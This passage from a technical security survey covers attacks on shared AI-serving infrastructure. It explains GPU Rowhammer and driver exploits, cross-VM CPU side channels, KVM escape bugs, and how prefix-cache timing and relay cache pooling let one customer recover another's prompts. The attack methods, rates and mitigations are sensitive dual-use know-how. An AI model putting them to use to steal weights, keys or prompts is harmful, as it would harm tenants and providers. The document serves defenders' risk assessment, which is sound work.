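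Prompts and KV caches are in the same GPU memory, so the attacker could presumably read them too, although nobody in these experiments tried. Speed would matter more for short-lived data. Lin and colleagues tested this with secret keys that cuPQC, an NVIDIA encryption library, keeps in GPU memory for about 0.6 milliseconds. They recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Weights are a much easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

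The attacker can also change how a model behaves. Lin and colleagues altered a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, while its code was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand categories. Running times changed by less than 7%, and checking the weights would not have detected the change.

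### What failed with the IOMMU on

An entry in a GPU page table also specifies whether the page is in GPU memory or the server's main memory, so an attacker who can edit the table can make the GPU read main memory. Nothing restricts these reads when the IOMMU is off, which is the default in the server's firmware settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

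The attack by Lin and colleagues got around the IOMMU's protection through a flaw in NVIDIA's driver. They describe it as defeating that protection, which is fair about the outcome but misleading about the cause, because the IOMMU worked as designed and confined the GPU to the buffers that the driver shares with the card. The driver trusted the messages in those buffers because normally only the card's own management hardware writes them. The attacker forged a message with a false length, and the driver copied more data than it had room for. This overwrote some of the driver's own pointers and let the attacker change four bytes at any address in the kernel, which is enough to give an ordinary program root access.

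The attacker must already know where the kernel is in memory, which takes a separate side channel, and the GPU needs a reset afterwards. But the fault doesn't depend on the type of memory chip. The researchers simulated the bit flips on a laptop GPU and on an L4, a server card, and the rest of the attack worked on both. They found dozens of places where the driver uses data from the GPU without checking it. NVIDIA could fix these in software.

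The result probably does not apply to a hypervisor with GPU passthrough. In that setup, the driver that fails runs inside the tenant's own VM, where the tenant is already the administrator, and the IOMMU confines the card to that VM's memory. To escape the VM, the attacker would need a similar fault in host software that reads what the GPU writes, and Lin and colleagues do not report one. The attacker's GPU also cannot hammer the GPU memory of other passthrough tenants, because their cards have separate memory chips.

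It is less clear whether tenants are safe on time-sliced vGPUs, because several VMs keep their data in the same chips. Lin and colleagues rule out their own method there because it depends on unified memory, which moves pages between the GPU and main memory automatically and which time-sliced vGPUs don't support. However, Hu and colleagues placed their page tables without unified memory, by mapping many virtual addresses to the same page. This approach may not be reliable, since Lin and colleagues report that a similar one crashed their program. Still, the lack of unified memory alone does not prove that vGPU tenants are safe.

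### Error correction

NVIDIA's main advice has been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On these workstation cards, ECC can repair one wrong bit in a protected group and detect two. It takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows programs by 3% to 10%. Hu and colleagues note that it is off by default, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off. Both groups ran their attacks with ECC off, so in the spring of 2026 a provider could reasonably have concluded that turning it on would be enough.

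By August this was no longer true. *GPUThor* (2026), from the Toronto laboratory behind the first GPU attack, reports 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier attacks on GPUs. With that many flips, several sometimes fall in the same protected group. Three wrong bits can look like a different single-bit error, which the hardware "corrects" to a wrong value without raising an alarm. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack gave an unprivileged program root access on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 with ECC on.

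ECC still makes the attack much harder to hide. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* mentions only two triple-bit errors. Double-bit errors, which the card detects but cannot repair, forced a reset of an A6000 about every two hours and stopped every program on it. Within a day the card reported that it needed replacing. A provider that monitors its cards should notice this, but by then other tenants will have lost their work.

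NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* summarises its recommendations as turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, monitoring error reports, and restricting untrusted workloads. The last recommendation conflicts with the business model of companies that rent out shared GPUs. Lin and colleagues suggest two more lasting repairs. The driver could keep page tables well away from user data, or the hardware could attach a cryptographic check to each page table entry.

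### Data-centre memory and partitions

The largest data-centre GPUs, including the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Lin and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on these GPUs. However, Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that flipped bits in HBM2 chips, so HBM is not immune. NVIDIA's notice, as Lin and colleagues read it, lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. HBM3 has error correction built into each chip, which helps, but Hu and colleagues note that *Phoenix*, an attack on CPU memory, overcame the same kind of protection in DDR5.

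A failed attack is weak evidence that a card is safe. Hu and colleagues found no flips on eight cards from the newer Ada generation, whose memory they describe as GDDR6X, even after adjusting their method to its longer refresh interval. They suspect that the chips have a better defence. But the first attack on the A6000 produced only two flips per bank, which made GDDR6 look highly resistant, and within about a year even ECC no longer protected the same card.

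Developers with the most valuable weights are less exposed for now, because very large models usually run on GPUs with HBM. Tenants who run smaller models in containers on shared GDDR6 cards are most at risk.

Lin and colleagues list MIG and confidential computing as untested. Each MIG partition has its own memory controllers, which may prevent a tenant from hammering rows that hold a neighbour's data. The attack doesn't need to hammer those rows, though, because it corrupts the attacker's own page table. Whether MIG stops it would therefore depend on whether the GPU rejects a page-table entry that points outside the partition.

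## Tests of whether a virtual machine can read the hypervisor or another tenant

Tenants who rent whole GPUs by passthrough have separate GPU memory, so bit flips on one card do not expose data on another. Their VMs still share processors and main memory, and second-stage page tables should prevent each VM from accessing the others' pages. Main memory holds plain-text prompts, the keys for encrypted connections and, at least while a server is loading a model, the weights. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several ways for a VM to read memory outside its own, and some worked on commercial clouds' production servers.

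### Instructions that a processor runs and then discards

When a program reaches a branch, such as a check that a number is within range, a modern processor predicts the outcome from past behaviour and starts running instructions on the predicted path before the outcome is known. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch. Running instructions whose results are later discarded is called transient execution.

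When the processor discards the results, it restores the program's registers and memory but not the caches. If the discarded instructions read a secret byte and used its value to choose which of 256 array positions to read next, only that position is now in the cache. An attacker who times a read of each position will find one faster than the rest, and its number is the secret byte. This method reveals the contents of memory and not just a victim's activity.

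Researchers disclosed the first flaws of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. VUSec, a security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, notes that eight years later specialists still doubted whether such flaws were a serious threat in practice. The attacker has to share a processor with the victim, the techniques require expert knowledge, and the data comes out slowly and with errors.

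### How two old flaws combined

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested those doubts on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, combines two flaws that the industry had known about since 2018 and considered under control.

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF) is a flaw in older Intel processors. Each page table entry marks whether its page is present in memory. If the page isn't present, the processor stops the lookup and reports an error, but the affected processors still check the L1 data cache, the small cache inside each core, for the address in the entry. If they find data there, they briefly pass it to the instructions that follow.

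A two-stage address lookup separates VMs. When the lookup stops early, the processor skips the second stage and treats the guest's address as a physical memory address. The guest can then read any of the server's data that is in the L1 cache of the core it runs on.

Intel fixed the fault in later chips. On older ones, the only complete remedy is to turn off the second-stage tables, which makes VMs far too slow. Providers instead try to keep other customers' data out of the L1 cache while a VM is running. The hypervisor empties the cache in certain cases before it starts a VM. A core can also run two instruction streams at once, called hyperthreads, that share this cache, so the scheduler never assigns them to customers who distrust each other.

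These measures leave a gap because one hyperthread can run the hypervisor while the other runs the guest. Providers could pause the guest whenever this happens, but that would also reduce performance a lot. The Linux documentation called the practical risk "debatable", and the hypervisor rarely handles another customer's secrets while it is serving the attacker's VM.

The second flaw is a piece of hypervisor code that takes a number from the VM, checks that it is within the length of an array, and reads the array at that position. The attacker supplies valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then supplies one far out of range. Before the check finishes, the processor reads whatever is at the resulting address. A full Spectre attack needs a second read that leaves a trace of the secret's value. This code has no such read, so researchers call it a half-Spectre gadget,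 and developers regarded such code as harmless on its own. Half-Spectre gadgets are very common. In 2020, Google tried to remove all the instances it could find from KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, but Hertogh and colleagues found another after a few hours of reading the code.

The combined attack uses a VM with two virtual CPUs running on the two hyperthreads of one core. One repeatedly calls the hypervisor with an out-of-range number, which brings a chosen piece of memory into the L1 cache. The other uses L1TF to read that memory before it leaves the cache. The scheduling rule that keeps other tenants off the core helps the attacker by putting both virtual CPUs on that core.

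Linux normally gives its kernel an address for every byte of the server's physical memory, so the chosen piece can belong to any VM on the machine, whichever core or memory controller that VM uses. Separating tenants by memory controller, which stopped the timing attack between GPUs, would therefore not help.

### Fifteen hours to a web server's key

The researchers rented whole production servers from Amazon and Google and ran the attacker's and victims' VMs on them, so no other customer's data was at risk. Both companies confirmed that these servers have the same hardware and software as shared ones and differ only in who may place VMs on them. Neither gave the researchers inside information about its hypervisor. The attack therefore crossed a real VM boundary on a production system, but the researchers did not test how an attacker would get onto the victim's server.

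The victims ran Nginx, a widely used web server, with its default settings. The attack targeted the private key that proves a website's identity. On Google's N1 machines, it read about one byte per second, and roughly half the bytes were wrong. Google attributed the high error rate to a defence it has not made public. The researchers worked around the errors by checking their results as they went. For example, the key is built from two large prime numbers, and a mistake almost always produces a number that isn't prime.

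Most of the time went on searching more than 800 gigabytes of memory for the array that the vulnerable code reads. The array led to the hypervisor's records of the attacker's own VM, and the attacker followed the addresses in them from one record to the next. These led to the list of programs on the host, then to the victim's VM and its page tables, and finally to the web server. In the main experiment, the attack succeeded in 25 of 28 runs, which took the following times on average:

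- 10.9 hours to find the physical address of the array in the hypervisor's code
- 2.6 hours to find the victim's VM
- 0.3 hours to find Nginx inside it
- 0.4 hours to read the key.

The total was 14.2 hours, but it varied widely because finding the array alone could take from half an hour to three days. The three failed runs never found the array.

Other tenants' activity made little difference to the attack. Hertogh and colleagues added three large VMs that kept the caches, disk and network busy, and sent the victim 100 web requests a second. All ten runs succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours. This is much stronger evidence than the GPU experiments provide, because most of those had no third tenant, and accuracy often fell in those that did.

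The attacker also did not need to know in advance which other tenants shared the server. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, describe an attacker who rents VMs anywhere, lists the other VMs on the server and the programs inside them, and then decides what to steal. Such an attacker needs to share a server with a particular company only when they want that company's model, rather than any company's data.

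Both companies knew which servers the researchers were using and when, but said their monitoring systems had detected nothing in several months of work. Google had been monitoring for some types of L1TF attack since 2018. The attack causes no errors that ordinary monitoring would record, so the absence of reports from customers or providers is weak evidence that nobody has used it.

### What changed when the hypervisor could not address guest memory

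The same attack was more accurate on Amazon's C5 machines, reading about 95% of bytes correctly at the same speed. It revealed that two other VMs were on the server, but no data from inside them. Both flaws were present, but Amazon removes guests' memory from the hypervisor's address space, so the vulnerable code has no address that would bring a guest's data into the cache.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* a policy of defending against types of attack that nobody yet knows how to carry out, and the policy worked in this case. After the disclosure, AWS said that its customers' data was not at risk from L1TF Reloaded. The experiment supports this for the main region of memory that the researchers examined. But according to their disclosure report, some of the hypervisor's records about a victim's VM still had an address elsewhere, and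 the attacker eventually read them. The researchers did not check whether guest data remained in places such as the buffers for disk and network traffic, and AWS did not give them a full list of what it removes.

Data about the host can also help an attacker exploit another fault. For example, Lin and colleagues' attack on NVIDIA's driver required the attacker to know where the kernel was in memory. It targeted a single operating system, not a hypervisor, but escaping a VM would often require the same information.

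Hertogh and colleagues told Amazon and Google about the attack in May 2025 and published it that August. They wrote a change to Linux that stops the processor from using the out-of-range number even transiently, and both companies installed it. Google also introduced address space isolation on its affected processors, so that the hypervisor normally runs without access to sensitive data. When the hypervisor needs such data, it switches to a fuller set of addresses and only then applies the protections that slow the processor. According to SecurityWeek, Google paid the researchers $151,515, the first reward at the highest level of its cloud programme.

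The change to Linux removes one piece of vulnerable code, but no existing tool can find every other piece like it. Making guest memory inaccessible to the hypervisor is therefore the more durable fix. It would also limit the damage from similar, undiscovered processor faults.

### The affected processors and GPU servers

L1TF affects Intel's server processors up to the Skylake generation, which went on sale in 2017. Skylake's successor, Cascade Lake, has a hardware fix. Google's N1 machines use Skylake or older processors, and Amazon's C5 machines use either Skylake or Cascade Lake. By Hertogh and colleagues' count, affected processors may be in 4 of Amazon's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors and in 4 of Google's 20 Intel-based types. The companies do not publish how many machines of each type they run.

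N1 is also the machine type that Google's customers use with older GPUs such as the T4 and V100, so some GPU servers are in the affected range. Servers for recent GPUs generally have newer processors. NVIDIA's own H100 server, for example, uses Intel's Sapphire Rapids generation, which L1TF does not affect. The largest models are therefore mostly safe from this attack, but companies that run smaller models on cheap, old GPUs may have been exposed before the fixes.

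None of the victims in these experiments ran an AI model. On a GPU server, the attack would reach prompts, keys and any copy of the weights in main memory. Weights that exist only in GPU memory should be out of reach, because L1TF reads data from the CPU's cache.

### VMScape and the separation of branch predictions

Researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that exploits the processor's branch predictor, in September 2025. Programs on a core share the predictor, so one program can train it to send another's transient execution to code of the attacker's choice. In response to earlier attacks, processor makers separated the predictions of guests from those of the host.

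That separation was incomplete. The host side of a typical Linux hypervisor has two parts: KVM, which runs inside the kernel, and an ordinary program, often QEMU, which imitates devices such as disks for the VM. According to the paper's abstract, in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, existing hardware protections dealt with the most obvious case of a guest controlling the host's predictions. But a guest could still influence predictions in QEMU. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that Linux applied its protection when the processor switched from one program to another, whereas QEMU can start running after a VM stops without such a switch.

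On AMD's Zen 4 processors, the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. It found and read a cryptographic key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes), according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*. This is much faster than the 15 hours on Google Cloud, but the researchers attacked standard hypervisor software rather than a production service with its own additional defences.

VMScape also reaches less memory. Hosts normally run a separate QEMU process for each VM, so the attacker reads the process that serves their own VM. That process may contain the provider's secrets, such as the key that encrypts the VM's disk, but it would not usually contain another tenant's weights or prompts. VMScape shows that a VM can read part of its hypervisor. To reach another tenant, an attacker would probably have to find something in that process that gives access to other systems.

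The risk is more direct for tenants who share a VM. QEMU can access all of its VM's memory, and the Linux documentation warns that an ordinary program in the VM could use QEMU to attack the VM's kernel. If a provider runs several customers' containers in one VM, a program in one container might be able to read data from the others this way.

The affected processors are more recent than those in *Rain*. The Linux documentation lists all of AMD's Zen processors and related ones from the Chinese company Hygon. Among Intel's processors, it lists the Skylake generation, some Cascade Lake parts, and Alder Lake and newer. Sapphire Rapids, the processor in NVIDIA's H100 server, uses the same core design as Alder Lake, so this flaw, unlike L1TF, affects the processors in servers for current GPUs.

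Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) said existing protections could address the problem. Linux now clears the predictor after a VM has run and before QEMU runs, and skips this step if the VM resumes without QEMU. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. A VM that often uses emulated devices would presumably slow down more, whereas a model running on a passthrough GPU should rarely need QEMU. On processors that run two hyperthreads per core, full protection may also require a setting that stops one hyperthread from influencing the other's predictions.

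### Newer processor flaws

A related problem emerged on current GPU servers in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports three transient-execution flaws in Turin, AMD's fifth generation of EPYC server processors. The affected machines include Google's G4 series, which has NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. Before telling customers, Google installed protections between VMs and between VMs and the host. However, one program may still be able to infer another's data inside the same VM until the customer updates the operating system and stops and restarts the VM.

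AMD had previously said that these processors were not vulnerable to two of the three flaws, which it disclosed for older chips in July 2025. Its correction is a reason for caution about any list of unaffected processors, including the ones above. Nobody has reported these flaws being used to attack customers.

Researchers also still find attacks on boundaries weaker than a VM. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) described the theft of a login token from another customer's program on Cloudflare's platform for small web applications. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack. A month later, Kovacs's *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (2026) reported a new method from VUSec against compilers that translate code while a program runs. It targets browsers, language runtimes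 and the operating-system kernel.

### How long it takes to steal weights or a key

The rates in these experiments are far too slow for copying a large model. Suppose a company's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. At VMScape's speed, reading them would take

10¹² bytes ÷ 32 bytes per second ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 990 years

Reading the 28 gigabytes in the earlier example would take about 28 years, but reading a 32-byte encryption key would take one second once the attacker had found it.

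The table compares these attacks with covert channels from the GPU experiments. The times do not include searching for the data or correcting errors.

| Method | Bytes per second | 32-byte key | 1 TB of weights | Cooperating sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded on Google Cloud | about 1 | 32 seconds | 31,700 years | Not needed |
| VMScape on AMD Zen 4 | 32 | 1 second | 990 years | Not needed |
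| Shared memory controller, separate GPUs | 2.5 | 13 seconds | 12,700 years | Needed |
| Memory barriers between MIG partitions | 196 | 0.2 seconds | 160 years | Needed |
| Access counters on Grace Hopper | 1,063 | 0.03 seconds | 30 years | Needed |

Two of the covert channels are faster than either CPU attack, but they need a program inside the victim's environment to send the data, and an attacker who has one may be able to send the data over the internet instead. The CPU attacks need no such program and let the attacker choose which addresses to read. Reading one byte per second this way is therefore a more serious result than receiving a thousand per second through a covert channel.

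If the same model runs on a thousand servers, an attacker on all of them could read a different thousandth of it from each, cutting the time needed from 990 years to about one. But the attacker would have to share every server with the victim for that whole year, at considerable expense, and the owner would have to keep using the same model throughout.

User data is much smaller than model weights. Reading a 1,000-character prompt takes about half a minute at 32 bytes per second and 17 minutes at one byte per second. The attacker would do better to read the text than the KV cache. The example model stores 131,072 bytes of cache per token, so reading the cache for one token would take over an hour at the higher speed. The prompt would also have to stay in memory long enough for the attacker to find it. A long system prompt is an easier target than a single user's question because a company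 sends it with every request.

### When a stolen key gives access to the weights

A stolen key is useful only if the attacker can reach what it unlocks. For example, an attacker with the key to an encrypted disk also needs the encrypted data to recover the weights, and the provider's storage system should block other customers from accessing that data.

Leaking a credential for the store that holds the weights is more dangerous. The serving program normally needs one to fetch the model when it starts. An attacker who reads it from memory may be able to use another computer to download the weights at full network speed. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes. The side channel has to leak only the credential, so the owner can no longer rely on the 990 years it would take to leak the weights themselves.

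A stolen credential gives an attacker the weights only if it is still valid, allows its holder to read them, and is accepted from the attacker's network. AWS gives VMs temporary credentials and replaces them frequently, which would stop an attacker who waited too long to use one, but would do less against an attacker who was still reading the victim's memory. In the runs on Google Cloud, reading the key took less than half an hour on average once the attacker had found the web server. An attacker at that stage could probably read the newest credential each time it changed. Owners would be better protected if they accepted requests for the weights only from their own network, or withdrew permission to read them once the server had loaded the model.

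The web server's key that the researchers stole would let an attacker impersonate the company's website and, if they could redirect customers' traffic, collect new prompts. It would not give access to the weights. The disclosure report says the key would also let the attacker decrypt the website's traffic. However, most current connections use a temporary key for each session, so the attacker would usually have to intercept them as they happened and could not decrypt previously recorded traffic.

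### Software faults that expose memory at full speed

The slow rates apply only to side channels. A bug in the hypervisor can let a VM access memory outside its own at the processor's normal speed. In the second half of 2026, researchers disclosed at least four Linux bugs that let a VM crash its host or access the host's memory.

In the clearest case, from November, researchers at the security company Terra Security used a VM on the cloud provider DigitalOcean to read about 127 gigabytes of its host's memory, according to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026). On a shared server, this memory can include other customers' VMs. It is also large enough to hold the 28-gigabyte model, whose weights would take about three seconds to copy within the server at an assumed 10 gigabytes per second.

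The fault is in nested virtualisation, which lets a VM run its own VMs. When a particular reset signal stopped the inner VM, KVM did not update the processor's record of where the outer VM's second-stage page table was. The record still pointed to memory that the kernel had freed. Once the kernel reused that memory, the guest could fill it with its own entries, and the processor followed them as if the hypervisor had written them. The forged entries could point to any physical page on the host, much as the bit flips in GPU page tables gave an attacker access to a whole card.

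Amazon's defence against L1TF Reloaded would not have stopped this. Removing guest memory from the hypervisor's address space limits what the hypervisor can read on an attacker's behalf, but here the VM's own page table pointed directly to the physical pages.

Only hosts with AMD processors and nested virtualisation enabled were vulnerable, and many of the providers the researchers surveyed had not enabled it. DigitalOcean repaired its servers without any action from customers. Nobody has reported that the fault was exploited outside research, but nobody has published a way to check for past attacks either. A security fix from 2022 had introduced the fault, which went unnoticed for nearly four years.

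The other faults are similar but differ in what researchers demonstrated:

- In July, Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, described a fault in nested virtualisation on Intel and AMD processors. The published demonstration crashed the host.
- The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reported a fault in September that can expose the host kernel's memory on Arm processors, again with nested virtualisation turned on. Grace Hopper also has an Arm processor.
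- In October, a guest read host memory in the live service of Vercel, a web-hosting company, as The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported. The researchers gained control of a host only in the laboratory.

Providers can repair such faults faster than they can replace processors, and turning off nested virtualisation removes three of the four. Until they are repaired, an attacker who exploits the right fault could take a whole model from main memory without stealing a credential. Encrypting each VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read offers some protection even then, but it has weaknesses too. In November, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two attacks on AMD's version, though these require a malicious host, not just a malicious tenant.

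## Tests of inference servers that many customers share

A repaired hypervisor does not protect the customers of a shared inference service from one another, because all their requests run inside one program, which the hypervisor treats as a single workload with a single memory. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies a timing leak that remains even when the operating system and hypervisor are assumed to be secure. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and a way to time the answers. According to *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024), encryption and hardware-protected environments do not close the leak either, because the program inside them still answers some requests faster because of what other customers have sent.

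### What a fast first token reveals

A language model computes the keys and values for each token from that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same text therefore produce the same KV cache entries up to the point where they differ. With prefix caching, serving programs keep these entries after a request has finished and reuse them for any later prompt with the same beginning. The server then has less prefill to do, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

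Zheng and colleagues approximate the prefill time as

time ∝ (n − k) × n

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and k the number already stored. With 600 of 800 tokens stored, prefill should take about a quarter of the usual time. The measured saving is smaller because network delays and other fixed costs don't shrink.

*KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (2026), a blog post, describes a small test in which an attacker and a victim shared one copy of vLLM on a rented RTX 3090. The victim's prompts all began with the same 619 tokens of secret instructions, and the attacker had five guesses at them. In a calibration run, the first output token took 120 milliseconds for new text and 69 for stored text, so a reasonable threshold is the midpoint, about 95. The attacker then tried each guess once.

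| Guessed instructions | Time to first token | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, different text | 133 ms | Not stored |
| Same company, wrong escalation policy | 133 ms | Not stored |
| The exact secret text | 76 ms | Stored |
| A different company | 136 ms | Not stored |
| A writing tutor | 136 ms | Not stored |

The attacker had to pad the guesses to nearly equal length, because the server can process a short wrong guess faster than a long right one. Each guess also works only once. Trying it puts it in the cache, so a second try would be fast whether or not anyone else had sent the text. The attacker learns that somebody recently used these instructions, but not who. The test was also easy, because there was little other traffic and the list of guesses included the right answer.

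### From confirming a guess to reading a prompt

An attacker who can detect when a guess matches one more token of an unknown prompt can recover the prompt token by token. Suppose a secret consists of eight words, each from a list of four. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets, but an attacker who can confirm each word before guessing the next needs at most 8 × 4 = 32 tests.

One extra token saves too little time to measure reliably, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, used the order of the answers instead. Their attack, PROMPTPEEK, targets SGLang, whose scheduler moves requests with the longest stored prefix to the front of the queue. It recovers each token in four steps:

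1. A language model on the attacker's own computer proposes likely next tokens.
2. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests, which end in an unlikely token. These keep the server busy and put the dummy text in the cache.
3. The attacker sends the candidates, followed by more dummies.
4. A correct candidate matches as much stored text as the dummies do, so its answer comes back among theirs. Wrong candidates match one token less and come back last.

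The researchers ran the attack on their own server, with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100. The table shows the number of prompts they recovered in full and the average number of candidates they tried per token.

| Prompts | Whole prompt, nothing known | Candidates per token | User's input, template known | Candidates per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 from a prompt marketplace | 56 | 212 | 170 | 132 |
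| 153 role-playing prompts | 120 | 126 | 151 | 68 |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 | 172 | 997 | 50 |

Wu and colleagues report success rates of 95% without background knowledge and 99% with the template, counting partial recoveries as successes. A few rare words accounted for most of the candidates tried. Over 90% of tokens took fewer than 10 candidates, but "Frank", from "Frankish Kingdom", took 4,093. With a known template for a fitness plan, 60 candidates were enough to learn the user's gender, age, weight and height.

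The counts leave out the dummy requests, so the attack takes more requests and is easier to notice than they suggest. Each round needs more dummies than the server's maximum batch size, which was 16, both before and after the candidates. In the test behind the table, the attacker tried one candidate at a time, so the real traffic was probably more than thirty times the figures shown. The attack also has to finish before the server discards the victim's entries. With up to 200 simulated users, each sending a request about every four minutes, the attacker recovered nearly the whole prompt. With more users, the server discarded the entries sooner and the attacker recovered less text.

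InputSnatch uses response times to guess whole fields of a form instead of single tokens. Zheng and colleagues imitated a medical service that inserts a patient's age, sex, illnesses, symptoms and other details into a fixed prompt. They ran vLLM with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on their own GPUs. The attacker had learned from real consultations which illnesses and symptoms tend to occur together. Without limits, the best method recovered the entire form in 49% of cases, but needed about 500,000 attempts on average. When the researchers limited the attack to five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and 250,000 tokens of cache, the best method recovered the entire form in 12.5% of cases, with about 1,100 attempts. Another method found the illnesses in 62% of cases, with about 2,200 attempts. An attacker would probably most want to know the illness, so the 12.5% figure understates the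 harm.

The same researchers tested a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A match skips the model, so the response time clearly showed whether one had occurred. Across 13 areas of law, the attacker found a question close enough to the victim's to produce a match in 43% to 100% of cases. A match reveals the subject of the victim's question but not its wording.

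Better guessing should reduce the effort that all these attacks require. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train the guessing model for this purpose in *OptiLeak*, and argue that people underestimated the risk because attacks in earlier studies took so much effort.

### Reused text in the middle of a prompt

Many services look up documents and insert them into the prompt after the customer's private text. Prefix caching rarely helps here because the private text differs from one customer to the next, and attacks on prefix caching fail for the same reason. In one test, a correct guess at the document saved 17.68 milliseconds when the text before it also matched, and 0.06 milliseconds when it didn't (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*).

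LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, can reuse a stored document wherever it appears in a prompt. It recomputes some of the entries where the document joins the new text, and how many depends on how well the two fit together. In the SpliceLeak attack, the attacker places a guessed token directly before a document that the victim also used. A correct guess leaves less to recompute. The attacker then works backwards through the victim's private text, one token at a time.

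On a local server with a 7-billion-parameter model, the attacker recovered ten tokens in each of 65 tasks. Each token took 63 requests, because the attacker timed 21 candidates three times each. The researchers had always included the right token among the candidates, so the 100% success rate shows that the timing is reliable but gives little evidence about whether an attacker could guess the text. They estimate that free text would need at least 100 candidates per token, or 300 requests if each is timed three times.

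The attacker also has to pad the guess to the length of the victim's private text, but an earlier step estimated that length from timing only to within about 30 tokens. The attack seems to need a more exact length.

As a defence, Sun and colleagues made the server do the same amount of recomputation for every guess. Correct guesses had typically been 104 milliseconds faster than wrong ones, and with the defence they were 9 milliseconds slower. They treat this difference as no signal, but if it is consistent, it might still help a patient attacker. They also padded private text to hide its length, which added less than 5 milliseconds. But they measured this with blocks of 16 tokens, while the attack exploited blocks of 256, which would need far more padding.

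### Caches in commercial services

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. They sent a prompt up to 25 times, then sent another with the same first 95% and timed the response. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Both prompts came from a single account in the first tests, then from two users in one organisation, and finally from two unrelated customers.

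Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numerical vectors for search. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared cached data only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation.

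The timing method can miss a cache. DeepSeek's responses reported cached tokens, but its response times showed no difference between cached and uncached prompts. The reported token counts confirmed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts token by token from these services, because they could not reliably detect one more cached token. They also doubted that the attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an early study of the same leak, was a practical threat. The attack ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kinds of prompts to expect, and took over 200 measurements per token.

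### Relays that merge their customers

Cache sharing between customers has since reappeared through relays, companies that forward requests to many model providers. OpenRouter, a large relay, normally uses its own account with each provider, so the provider sees all of OpenRouter's customers as one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts when customers used them directly, but found sharing at all three when customers went through OpenRouter. At Groq, every request that reported cached tokens had reused another customer's text, while at OpenAI only 4.8% of requests did. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

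In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in August on 28 of OpenRouter's most-used models. Twelve let one account detect another's text, one did not, and the other 15 gave no clear result or went untested. The researchers didn't need to measure timing because many providers state in each response how many input tokens came from the cache. This count can show when a match grows by a single token, which the timing in the 2024 audit could not.

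The researchers used it to recover an unknown text through a commercial relay, with their own account as the victim. The attacker correctly identified all eight words of the secret, each from a list of four, as in the earlier example. The 32 tests became 258 requests because the attacker had to check that each match came from the victim and not from the attacker's own probes, which included repeating the whole attack without the victim's text. The researchers estimate that it would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 possible words. Two attempts with eight possible words failed because one request in each missed the cache. Many providers also report the count only in steps of 128 tokens, which hides most single-token matches.

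### Batching and the choice of experts

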